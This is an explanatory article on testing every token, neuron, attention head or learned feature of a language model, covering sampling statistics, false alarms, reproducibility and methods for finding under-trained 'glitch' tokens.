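# Testing Every Token, Neuron, Feature and Attention Head of an AI Model

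## What does it mean to test every component of a model?

Researchers mostly test AI models by sampling. They pick some prompts, score the model's answers and infer how it behaves on other prompts. Some parts of a model, however, form finite lists, such as the units of text it can take in or the small processing units inside it. A *full sweep* applies one measurement to every member of such a list. Programmers did this to ordinary arithmetic code well before anyone did it to a language model, and arithmetic is the easiest example to follow.

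The programmer Bruce Dawson argued for testing every possible input in a blog post, *There's Only Four Billion Floats* (2014). A float is a number stored in 32 bits, each of which is 0 or 1, so a function that takes one float has 2³², or 4,294,967,296, possible inputs. Dawson could test all of them in about ninety seconds. He was responding to someone else's blog post, which advertised fast new versions of three rounding functions. One of them, ceil, should round a number up to the next whole number and leave whole numbers unchanged, but the new version gave wrong answers for many inputs, including the number one.

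A ceil function that rounds up by adding one half and then rounding to the nearest whole number is right for some inputs and wrong for others. For 2.3, it gives 2.8 and then 3, which is right. But processors by default round ties to the even neighbour, so 1 becomes 1.5 and then 2, which is wrong, while 2 becomes 2.5 and then 2, which is right. Very small positive numbers also fail, because the processor rounds their sum with one half to 0.5 and then to 0, when the correct answer is 1. A programmer who tried 2, 2.3 and −7.8 would see three correct results. One repaired version of ceil handled everything except the bit patterns that stand for "not a number".

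Numerical programmers still work this way. *RLIBM-32* (2021) presents a library of elementary functions for 32-bit numbers that returns the correctly rounded result for every input. Its reference answers were computed to as many as 400 bits of precision. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia* (2025) describes a test bench with five settings: seconds, minutes, hours, days and exhaustive. On the timed settings, the program moves through a function's inputs in equal steps and skips those in between, so the "minutes" setting takes about a minute for each of 24 functions. The "exhaustive" setting tests every number in the function's domain.

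In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) cite Dawson as loose inspiration for testing a whole vocabulary in the same way. They had reward models, which score a response to a prompt with one number, score every possible one-token answer to a question. Both tests cover every case, but the reward model results are harder to judge. Dawson could check each result against an older ceil function that everyone trusted, whereas nobody has a trusted table of the scores a reward model should give to 128,000 tokens. The test therefore produces a complete ranking, and a person still has to decide which parts of it are faults.

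### The parts, in the order text passes through them

A program called a tokenizer cuts a language model's input text into *tokens* and replaces each with an ID number. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, some whitespace or a byte-level fragment, as Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026). Some tokens are control codes that mark, for example, the start of a user's turn. The model's makers settle its *vocabulary*, the complete list of tokens, before training. The tokenizer splits a word missing from this list into several shorter tokens.

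The model then looks up each ID in a table and replaces it with an *embedding*, a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying and changing the insides of language models, describes the table as a matrix with one row for each vocabulary item, so the embedding of token number 500 is row 500. Some models add information about the token's position at this point, while others, such as Llama, introduce it later, inside the attention step.

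From there the vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks, and each block adds its output to the vector it received. If x is the vector at one position, the layer computes

x′ = x + (the sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x″ = x′ + (the output of the feed-forward neurons)

and hands x″ to the next layer. The additions matter for testing. Because each component contributes its own term, a researcher can set that term to zero, or replace it with an average value, and measure how the model's output changes. This is *ablation*.

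An *attention head* moves information between positions. For each position, it gives that position and each earlier one a weight, with the weights summing to one, and uses these weights to average vectors derived from those positions. In the sentence "Anna thanked Ben because she was tired", a head might put most of its weight on "Anna" when the model processes "she". A layer has several heads that run in parallel, each with its own weight matrices.

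A *neuron* works on one position at a time. In the standard form it has two sets of weights, k and v. The model multiplies k with x′ and passes the result through a fixed function σ, which gives the neuron's activation:

s = σ(x′ · k)

The neuron then adds s times v to the vector, so k determines what the neuron responds to and v determines what it contributes when it responds. Many recent models use a gated variant, in which the activation is a product of two terms and can be strongly negative or strongly positive. This complicates even the counting, since a neuron may respond to one thing with positive values and to another with negative ones.

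After the last layer, the model scores each token i by taking the dot product of the vector h at the final position with row i of an output matrix, which again has one row for each vocabulary item. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the program that runs the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Every run of a language model therefore already includes a small full sweep, because it scores every token that could come next in the given context. This is feasible only because the sweep stops at the next token. With 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible continuations of length twenty.

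### Learned features

Neurons make an awkward list to study, because many of them are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers often look for a better set of units by training a second, smaller network called a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). It takes a vector x from inside the model, turns it into a much longer vector a in which most entries are zero or close to it, and then rebuilds an approximation x̂ from a. In the formulation that Zhang and colleagues give, training minimises

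‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the trade-off between them. Each entry of a has a matching direction, called a *feature*, that the autoencoder uses in the reconstruction. The full set of features is called a dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) defines features as "patterns of activity that we hope are human interpretable".

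A model has a fixed number of neurons, but whoever trains the dictionary chooses the number of features. *Llama Scope* (2024) provides 256 autoencoders for the layers and sublayers of Llama-3.1-8B, some with about 32,000 features and others with about 128,000. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 has 16 million. None of these figures is the true count of concepts in the model, and training a dictionary of another size on the same layer would produce a different list of features. The reconstruction x̂ also leaves out part of x, so a researcher can examine every feature in the dictionary and still miss part of what the layer computes.

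### How long the lists are

The models in this table are OpenAI's GPT-2, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, which are older models with public weights. Published sweeps rely heavily on such models because outside researchers cannot examine each neuron of a model they can use only through a chat window.

| List | Model | Members | Where the number comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens | GPT-2 | 50,257 | 256 single bytes, 50,000 learned merges, one end-of-text marker |
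| Tokens | Llama 3 | 128,256 | 128,000 text tokens, 256 control tokens |
| Tokens | Gemma | 256,000 | size set by the tokenizer's makers |
| Attention heads | GPT-2 Small | 144 | 12 layers × 12 heads |
| Neurons | GPT-2 XL | 307,200 | 48 layers × 6,400 neurons |
| Neurons | Llama-3.1-8B | 458,752 | 32 layers × 14,336 neurons |

Both neuron counts come from completed studies of every neuron in a model. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) came with a machine-written explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) did the same for the 458,752 neurons in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. It labelled each neuron's positive and negative directions separately, which doubled the list to 917,504 entries.

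All of these lists are short by Dawson's standard. The list of floats is about 9,000 times as long as the longest list in the table. But each measurement takes far more computation, because testing one token requires a pass through the whole model, while testing ceil on one float takes only a few processor instructions.

### Swept list and fixed context

Testing every token is different from testing every neuron, attention head or feature, because tokens are inputs. A researcher can feed each one to the model in turn, so the vocabulary is itself the list of test cases. Neurons, heads and features are internal and do nothing until some text activates them, so a researcher has to choose the text before describing them all.

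Zhang and colleagues make the same point about the usual methods. Ranking neurons or features by the size of their activations needs no training but depends on the input data. Ablation also depends on the input data, because it compares the model's output on a particular prompt, such as the score of a particular next token, with and without the component. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small by ablation takes one normal run and 144 altered runs for each prompt, so it covers every head but only a sample of possible prompts.

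Some measurements use only the model's weights, so they don't require a sample of text. Without running the model, a researcher can compute the length of every row of the embedding matrix, or multiply each neuron's output weights by the output matrix to see which tokens that neuron promotes. But the neuron calculation describes only what the neuron would add directly to the final scores. It doesn't measure when the neuron fires or what later layers do with its contribution.

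When a study has "all" or "every" in its abstract, it helps to identify the *swept list*, which is the set of items the researchers went through completely, and the *fixed context*, which is everything they held constant or only sampled while they did it.

For the neuron descriptions by Choi and colleagues, the swept list is every neuron in the model's feed-forward blocks. The fixed context is a set of excerpts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations, and from 10 billion tokens of web pages. Each excerpt was at most 95 tokens long, and the first 30 were a standard chat opening. Choi and colleagues divided the excerpts into three equal parts and, for each neuron, gave the explaining model the excerpts from one part that produced the most extreme activations. A neuron that responds mainly to something deep in a long document, or to a kind of text that neither collection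 contains, would still get a description, but it could easily be wrong. Choi and colleagues also note that some behaviours they wanted to understand depended on weaker activations than the ones they had collected. Their sweep supports the claim that every neuron got a description, but gives much less support to a claim that no neuron does anything surprising.

Even Dawson's test of all four billion floats has a small fixed context, the hardware's rounding mode at the time. There are only a few rounding modes, so a careful tester can repeat the run for each one. The vocabulary sweep by Christian and colleagues is harder to complete in this way. It covers every token, but only as the entire reply to one question: "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They also tried other wordings, but no finite list would include every sensible question.

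The second question has the longest answer for learned features, because the list of features being tested depends on earlier choices. The fixed context includes the text that activates the features during the sweep, as well as the dictionary's layer, size, training text and value of λ.

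## What can a full sweep show that a sample cannot?

Suppose a tester puts each token of Llama 3's vocabulary into the same prompt, one at a time, and checks whether the model's answer turns into nonsense. After 128,256 runs, the tester can list every token that does this in that prompt, or say that none does. If each run also produces a score, the tester knows the highest and lowest scores in the vocabulary and the rank of every token. Someone who tried 1,000 random tokens and saw no nonsense can only put a fairly loose upper limit on the number of bad tokens.

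### The chance of missing every bad token

Let the list have N tokens, of which k are bad, and let the tester draw n of them at random without drawing any token twice. The first draw misses the bad tokens with probability (N − k)/N. One good token is then gone, so the next draw misses with probability (N − k − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying all n terms gives

P(miss all) = C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

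where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With a single bad token this reduces to 1 − n/N. With several it is close to (1 − n/N)ᵏ, as long as k is small compared with the list, because each bad token has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying outside the sample.

| Bad tokens among 128,256 | Chance that 1,000 random tokens miss them all | Random tokens needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
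| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.992 | 121,844 |
| 10 | 0.925 | about 33,200 |
| 100 | 0.457 | about 3,780 |
| 1,000 | 0.0004 | about 380 |

A sample of 1,000 tokens works well if nearly one token in a hundred is bad, but it is close to useless if there is only one bad token in the whole vocabulary. To have a 95% chance of finding that token, the tester has to try 95% of the vocabulary, and testing the rest takes little more work.

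Extremes are just as hard to sample. A random sample of 1,000 tokens shows roughly what a reward model's high scores look like, but it has only a 0.8% chance of including the highest-scoring token. On average, the best token in such a sample ranks about 128th in the full list.

In practice nobody knows k. A tester with a clean sample wants to know how large the share of bad items, p, could still be. If the n draws are treated as independent, a clean sample has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true share were higher than that, a clean sample would turn up less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound.

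Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They give the formula for samples larger than 30. A surgeon with 100 uneventful operations can rule out only complication rates above roughly 3%. For the 1,000 clean tokens, the bound is 0.3%, so the vocabulary could still contain up to about 385 bad ones.

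Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests in which a model answers a set of adversarial prompts. If the model's harm rate is at least 1%, the chance that 299 prompts produce no harmful answers is below 5%. AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts, is more than large enough for this test. Kaur also calculates how well a clean result distinguishes a given harm rate from one half as high. With 520 prompts, a clean result is about fourteen times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. When the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts can't double the odds in favour of the lower rate. These figures assume roughly independent trials and a fixed rule for what counts as harm.

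### When a sample is the better tool

A sample is still nearly as good as a full sweep for estimating an average, and it takes far less computation. A random sample of 1,000 tokens will estimate the share of tokens with some common property to within about three percentage points. That error depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the vocabulary size, so it would be almost the same for 128 million tokens as for 128 thousand. Full-length prompts are too numerous to test one by one, so a tester has to sample them or find some way to reason about many at once.

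A sweep and a sample also answer different questions. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, separate whether any input makes a program fail from how often it fails in use. They write the second quantity, for a program with finitely many inputs, as a weighted sum:

failure rate = sum over all inputs x of D(x) · f(x)

where f(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 otherwise, and D(x) is the probability that x comes up in practice. A full sweep supplies every f(x) but says nothing about D. Suppose 100 tokens in a vocabulary are bad, and together they make up one in ten million of the tokens that users type. Then 0.08% of the vocabulary is faulty while the failure rate per token typed is 0.00001%. Whether that is reassuring depends on whether anyone might type such a token deliberately. For an ordinary user the rate is what matters; an attacker needs only one bad token,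 so the sweep is more relevant.

Ray and Thakkar's own method combines exhaustive reasoning with sampling. In their example, a safety monitor receives a whole number, and small numbers are far more common than large ones. A solver, which is a program that reasons about a whole set of inputs symbolically instead of running each one, proves that no number below 50 can cause a fault. Those numbers make up 99.43% of what the monitor will receive in use, so the tool samples only the remaining 0.57%, where each draw is about 176 times as informative as a draw from all inputs. On programs whose failures are rare and concentrated like this, the tool needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling to certify the same interval.

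### False alarms in a long list

A sweep can reach every token and still be wrong about some of them. With 128,256 answers to check, the tester in the opening example will usually need a program to decide which ones are nonsense. If that program wrongly flags 1% of good tokens, the sweep will produce about 1,283 flags even when the vocabulary has no bad tokens. If there are 100 bad tokens and the program catches them all, the tester will get about 1,380 flags, of which 7% are real. In a sample of 1,000, the same program would raise about ten false alarms, few enough for a person to check by hand.

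False negatives weaken the claim that no token is bad. If there is only one bad token, a judge that misses 5% of bad tokens has a 5% chance of missing it, even in a full sweep. That is far better than the sample's 99.2% chance of missing it, but a sweep that finds no bad tokens shows only that there are none this judge could recognise.

The usual remedy for false alarms is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable overall risk by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false alarm across the vocabulary at 5%, a token must have a p-value below 0.05/128,256, or about 3.9 in ten million, to be flagged. This works because the chance that at least one of many events happens is never larger than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are independent. With normally distributed noise, a flagged token has to stand about 4.9 standard errors above the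 average, compared with 2.3 at the 1% level, so the test misses many tokens with real but weaker effects. A tester who can recheck the flagged tokens may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong, which allows some false alarms but misses fewer real effects.

Some results of a sweep need no such correction. For example, the recorded numbers show which token got the highest score in one prompt. Broader claims based on those numbers can be wrong, such as the claim that a neuron "responds to sentiment" because its activations correlate with the sentiment of some sample sentences.

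*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time, with no correction for the number of brain locations tested, found places in the fish's brain whose signal tracked the emotions in the pictures. For the paper's AI version, researchers gave random weights to BERT, an older language model, so it had learned nothing. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the review was positive. Some of the correlations were significant at the 5% level.

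A correction for multiple comparisons would remove those correlations, but not every false finding. A classifier trained on the activations of the same random network also predicted sentiment with some success, because even a random network passes along information about which words it received. An effect like that can be much larger than chance and still show nothing about what the model learned in training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights and checking whether the trained network does better. For a sweep of neurons or heads, this means testing the same number of components again in the random copy.

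### Why the top of the list is exaggerated

Researchers usually look first at the top of a swept list, where the scores are least trustworthy. If each measured score is a true value plus random noise, a token can reach the top because its true value is high or because noise raised its score, and the highest scores usually reflect both. In the extreme case where all 128,256 tokens have the same true value and the noise has a standard deviation of one point, the top token will score about four and a half points too high on average. If true values and noise are normally distributed with equal spread, about half of a top token's lead over the average is noise.

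Geneticists have long had this problem because they also run full sweeps. A genome-wide association study tests hundreds of thousands of genetic variants, often close to a million, for a link with a disease, and the top variants tend to show smaller effects in repeat studies. This is called the winner's curse. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes it both as ranking bias, which is greatest for the variants nearest the top, and as selection bias, which comes from reporting only variants that pass a strict threshold such as 5 × 10⁻⁸. That threshold is the Bonferroni correction for a million tests at 5%. Making the threshold stricter reduces false positives but inflates the surviving estimates more.

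*The projack* examines a psoriasis study that tested 480,000 genetic variants in 1,350 patients and 1,400 healthy people. A larger replication, with 5,000 people in each group, tested ten of the most significant variants, and all ten had weaker effects. The largest initial effect shrank comparatively little, so a top result can be mostly real, but the first study alone couldn't show which ones were.

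The cleanest way to correct selection bias is to choose the winners with one set of data and measure them with another. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on selection bias in randomised experiments, reports that methods which separate selection from estimation bring the bias close to zero but leave less data for each step. The bias is worst when samples are small, noise is large and the candidates are nearly tied. When one candidate is far ahead, there is little bias to correct and the uncorrected estimate is often more accurate.

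In a model sweep, a flagged token has to be retested in new prompts, and a flagged neuron on text that played no part in selecting it. Running the same prompt again will usually return the same score, including any part of it that came from that prompt's oddities, and reward model scores in particular can depend on the wording of the question. Retesting this way is usually practical. Trying 1,283 flagged tokens in 20 new prompts each takes 25,660 runs, a fifth as many as the original sweep. If the judge's errors on a new prompt are independent of its errors on the old one, a single retest cuts 1,283 false alarms to about 13.

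### Getting the same number twice

A complete ranking is less useful if it comes out differently on another computer. This can happen even if the model always chooses the most probable token rather than picking at random. Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model adds up millions of numbers for every token, and the order depends on how the software divides the work.

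Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of the variation users see to batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. Repeating the same computation in the same batch gives identical bits, but the software may split up the sums differently when the batch size changes. The company asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26.

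The number format also affects whether results can be reproduced. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025), Yuan, Li and colleagues ran four models under twelve combinations of graphics chip, number of chips and batch size. One model's accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format that keeps between two and three significant decimal digits, and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The answers diverged where two tokens were almost tied. In one run "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Many everyday uses can tolerate this, but *LLM-42* (2026) says evaluation runs, safety audits and regression tests need bit-for-bit reproducibility.

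A sweep often needs only one pass through the model per item, so small differences between runs can't build up over a long answer. Vera Zúñiga (2026) designed the vocabulary sweep in *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* around this. For each token t, the program gave the model t twice and nothing else, then recorded the most probable next token. If that token is t, t is a fixed point. Otherwise, the recorded token is t's destination. The program then measured each item again and saved the result only if both measurements matched bit for bit.

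Vera Zúñiga mapped nineteen models to test whether these maps reveal which family a model belongs to, such as EleutherAI's Pythia series, and registered the measures in advance. The first measure counted the tokens that were fixed points in one model but not in the other. It worked badly because that count mostly reflects how many fixed points each model has; the sizes of the two sets explained about 83% of it. The replacement measures how often two models send the same token to the same place. For ten of the twelve models that could be scored, the most similar of the other eighteen models came from the same family. This success rate of 0.8333 compares with 0.1389 by chance and 0.5833 for the fixed-point sets in an earlier comparison among the twelve alone.

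Each model's own map covers its entire vocabulary, which for many of these models is about 50,000 tokens, but the comparisons between models cover only a small part of it. Different tokenizers produce different tokens, so Vera Zúñiga fixed a list of 4,090 strings beforehand, mainly frequent English words and printable characters, and kept those that are a single token in every model. That left 3,471 strings for the twelve models trained on a public text collection called the Pile, and 3,355 for all nineteen. The headline figure of 0.8333 is therefore based on a chosen subset of common strings, about 7% of a 50,000-token vocabulary. It excludes rare and strange tokens, which are often the reason for sweeping a vocabulary. Adding one model with a vocabulary for a non-Latin script cut the number of shared strings from 3,471 to 152.

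Whether repeated measurements match exactly also depends on the number format. In 32-bit arithmetic, grouping the tokens into different batches changed none of 18,254 results, but in bfloat16 it changed 163 of 3,683. Switching the same weights from one format to the other changed 2% of destinations for one model and 80% for another, so the number format is part of the fixed context, just as the prompt is. Vera Zúñiga tried discarding near-ties, where the winning token barely beat the runner-up. That made the results stable but removed the differences between models that the study was meant to measure.

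A perfectly repeatable result can still reflect the test more than the model. In an earlier paper, *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (2026), Vera Zúñiga arranged tokens in a ring and had a model repeatedly replace each one based on its neighbours. Below a certain level of randomness, the ring froze into a state dominated by a single token, the line break. This transition came from the set-up, though Zúñiga could measure it to three decimal places. Putting one start-of-text marker in front of the same model's input cut the line break's share of the ring from 74% to 24%. Zúñiga had taken such readings for properties of the models for four months, and now recommends changing the model while keeping the test fixed, then changing the test while keeping the model fixed, to see which change affects the result. For a vocabulary sweep, that means running the whole list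 again, once with a different prompt and once on a different model.

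## What have vocabulary sweeps found about defective tokens?

Rumbelow and Watkins found the best-known defective token, " SolidGoldMagikarp" (which begins with a space), by accident, as they describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023). They were sorting the tokens of GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with almost the same vocabulary, into clusters of related meaning. To see what a cluster was about, they looked up the token nearest its centre, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" kept coming up, along with other odd strings such as " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Web searches explained little, so they asked ChatGPT, which couldn't repeat most of the strings and returned "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp".

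They then used a script to ask an instruction-following version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. They discarded the tokens that came back more or less intact, which left a few thousand. They asked ChatGPT to copy these in lists of 50, and this narrowed the suspects to 374. They classed about 133 of these as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused". The confused ones are mostly pieces of common words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website". GPT-3's responses to the weird ones included claims that it couldn't hear, spellings of unrelated words, and insults. One of its replies to a request to repeat " guiActiveUn" was "You are a banana."

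Only the first step covered every token, and it used one model and one style of prompt. In the second step, each token shared its prompt with 49 other suspected tokens, which may have affected the result. GPT-3 gave varying answers to the same prompt, even when set to always choose the most probable token. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that rounding errors determined the choice when the top tokens were almost equally probable. They called their list a starting point, and a slightly different procedure would probably have produced a slightly different list.

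### How a token can go untrained

Developers build most tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. A program starts with single bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a body of text, adds it to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. The developers then train the model, often on different and more carefully filtered text. Many of the strange strings look like leftovers from online shops, Reddit threads and game logs, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a Reddit username. If a username is common in the tokenizer's text but nearly absent from the model's, it gets an ID and a row in the embedding matrix, but training hardly updates that row.

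A token can also go untrained when the tokenizer and the model are trained on the same text. To build "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", byte-pair encoding first had to create "oreAndOnline" and "InstoreAndOnline". Wherever the long string occurs, the tokenizer merges it into the longest token, so the model never receives the intermediate ones unless they also occur elsewhere. *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, a follow-up post by Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), lists fourteen such families of nested tokens.

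Both routes produce *under-trained tokens*, which appeared rarely or never in the model's training data. "Glitch token" is a looser name for any token that makes a model misbehave. Most under-trained tokens are probably glitch tokens, but it is much less certain that most glitch tokens are under-trained. This accounts for much of the difference between the counts below.

### Finding suspects in the weights

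If training barely changes a token's weights, we should be able to detect that from the weights, but the sign to look for differs between models. In GPT-J and the smallest GPT-2, the weird tokens sit very close to the centre of the token embeddings, but in GPT-2 XL, Rumbelow and Watkins found them among the tokens furthest from the centre.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) replaced this pattern-spotting with measures based on how training works. Its method has three steps, and the first needs only the tokenizer. A program converts each token ID into text and feeds that text back through the tokenizer. If a different ID or several IDs come out, the token is unreachable, which means no typed text can produce it. Such tokens usually come from configuration mistakes or from clashes between learned tokens and manually added ones. The program sets them aside, along with tokens that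 hold only part of a character and so can't form valid text alone.

The second step ranks the remaining tokens by how unused their weights look. Take the output matrix first. Let h be the model's vector at the final position, uᵢ the matrix row for token i, and pᵢ the probability that the model gives to token i. Let yᵢ be 1 if token i really comes next in the training text and 0 if it doesn't. With the usual training loss and a step size η, simple gradient descent changes the row by

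Δuᵢ = −η (pᵢ − yᵢ) h

For a token that never comes next, yᵢ is always 0, so every step pushes its row a little way against h. All the unused tokens get pushed in the same directions, which leaves their rows pointing roughly the same way. Developers usually leave some rows that certainly correspond to no text, such as placeholders reserved for later use. Land and Bartolo average those known unused rows to get a vector m and compute each token's cosine distance from it:

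d(t) = 1 − (uₜ · m) / (‖uₜ‖ ‖m‖)

The distance is 0 when a row points in the same direction as m and 1 when the two are at right angles, so the tokens with the smallest distances are the most suspicious.

In a model with separate input and output matrices, a token's input embedding gets a gradient only when the token appears in the text. Otherwise the embedding stays at its small random starting values or, if the developers use weight decay, shrinks by a fixed factor at every step. An unusually short input embedding is therefore a sign of an unused token. Many models use one matrix for both input and output, an arrangement called tied embeddings. In these models, output-side updates also change the rows of tokens that never appear in the input, so length becomes unreliable and the cosine distance is the better indicator.

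The third step tests the most suspicious 2% or so on the model itself, using three prompts designed to make it repeat each candidate token. A token counts as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1% in all three, at the point where it should be repeated. This criterion is strict, so a token that the model repeats with a probability of only 10% would pass as normal.

| Model | Candidates tested | Confirmed | Share of candidates | Share of vocabulary |
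| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 2,540 | 556 | 22% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 2B | 5,117 | 3,161 | 62% | 1.2% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 993 | 10 | 1% | 0.02% |

Land and Bartolo usually confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary as defective in the models they examined. Gemma 2B's share was above that range, and GPT-NeoX 20B's was far below it. The Gemma count is probably too low, because 62% of the tokens above the cut-off failed and the failures are unlikely to stop just below it.

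### What the shortcut misses

For OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, Land and Bartolo ran the repetition prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens as well as on the 993 most suspicious ones. The full run confirmed 191 tokens and the filtered run 175. So about 92% of the finds came from 2% of the tests. (The paper's main list gives 178 for OLMo, since the count shifts a little with the indicator that does the ranking.)

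The filter works. About one in six of the 993 suspects failed, compared with 16 of the other 48,582 tokens, or about one in 3,000. A random sample of 993 tokens would have contained about four failures. For a developer who wants to clean up a vocabulary, finding 175 of the 191 failing tokens is nearly as useful as finding them all. But showing that no other token in OLMo fails this test requires the full run, because the 16 tokens the filter missed have weights that look fairly ordinary.

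The 92% also comes from a single model. Most models have only a filtered count, so nobody knows how many tokens the filter missed, and the Gemma result suggests that a fixed 2% cut-off can miss a lot. Even the full OLMo run left out unreachable tokens and pieces of characters. A model can also copy a token correctly when it has not learned what the token means, so passing the repetition test is fairly weak evidence that a token works properly.

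Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a broader test in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*. They asked models to repeat each token, spell it with hyphens and count its characters, and they called it a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. They tested 182,517 tokens across seven models with three vocabularies and found 7,895 glitch tokens, about 4%. They sorted the tokens into five types and the bad answers into five kinds of symptom. The most common symptoms were spelling mistakes and random characters. In one example, an OpenAI model gave a sensible answer to a question about the game studio Nitrome, but started talking about curry when deleting one space turned "The Nitrome" into the single token " TheNitrome".

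Li and colleagues also built a shortcut, GlitchHunter, which relies on glitch tokens lying close together in embedding space. It links neighbouring tokens into a graph, splits the graph into clusters, tests the clusters and repeats the process on the suspicious ones. This took 73% fewer queries than testing every token, but on average it found only 63% of the glitch tokens, compared with 92% for OLMo. Part of the gap may come from the looser definition of a glitch token, which includes many tokens whose weights wouldn't be expected to look unusual.

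### Searching by uncertainty

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, took a different approach and looked for tokens that leave the model unsure what to say. Their prompt asks the model to repeat a token and already contains the start of the reply, so the next thing the model produces should be the token itself. They measure the uncertainty at that point by the entropy

H(t) = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

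where the sum runs over every token v that could come next. If the model puts all its probability on one token, H is 0. If it spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, H would be about 11.8.

Measuring H for every token would be a full sweep, so GlitchMiner estimates it instead. From a starting token t₀ with embedding e₀, the program computes how H changes as the embedding moves in each direction, and then predicts the entropy of nearby tokens:

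H(t) ≈ H(t₀) + ∇H(t₀) · (eₜ − e₀)

This straight-line estimate is accurate only over short distances, so the program applies it to the 32 nearest untested tokens. It runs the eight with the highest predicted entropy through the model, moves to the one with the highest measured entropy and repeats the process. A token counts as defective only if it fails the repetition prompt and two differently worded prompts, which removes many false alarms.

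Across ten models, all from 2024 or earlier, the first 1,000 tokens that GlitchMiner picked contained 612 glitch tokens on average, and the first 2,000 contained 980. Both figures were about 10% higher than the best earlier method's in a comparison that included Land and Bartolo's indicators and GlitchHunter. The second thousand still yielded 368 glitch tokens, so the search was far from finished. A search guided by entropy will also tend to find confident mistakes late, because a model that always turns "bsite" into "website" may show very little uncertainty.

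### Candidates without any test

The fastest approach never runs the model. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, analysed only the output matrix of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and of two smaller models. The method uses singular value decomposition, a standard way of describing every row of a matrix by its coordinates along a set of perpendicular directions, with the most important directions first. If Sₖ is the weight of direction k and Uₜₖ is token t's share in it, the token's score is

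score(t) = Σₖ Sₖ |Uₜₖ|

Tokens with low scores are suspect. Each Sₖ Uₜₖ is one coordinate of the token's row, so the score is the sum of the coordinates' absolute values. It will usually rise and fall with the row's Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The score is therefore probably close to a measure of the output row's length, which makes this test similar to Land and Bartolo's length test on the input side.

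Miyashita flagged every token that scored more than two standard deviations below the mean. For GPT-OSS-120B, this gave 9,819 candidates, or 4.9% of the vocabulary. The count doesn't show how many tokens are defective, because a cut-off like this flags some tokens in almost any model. If the scores followed a bell curve, 2.3% of tokens would fall below it however well the developers had trained the model, and for Gemma-2-2B the share was 2.2%. The lowest scores in GPT-OSS-120B belong to reserved entries at the end of the vocabulary that stand for no text, and in Gemma-2-2B they belong mostly to single characters and control characters.

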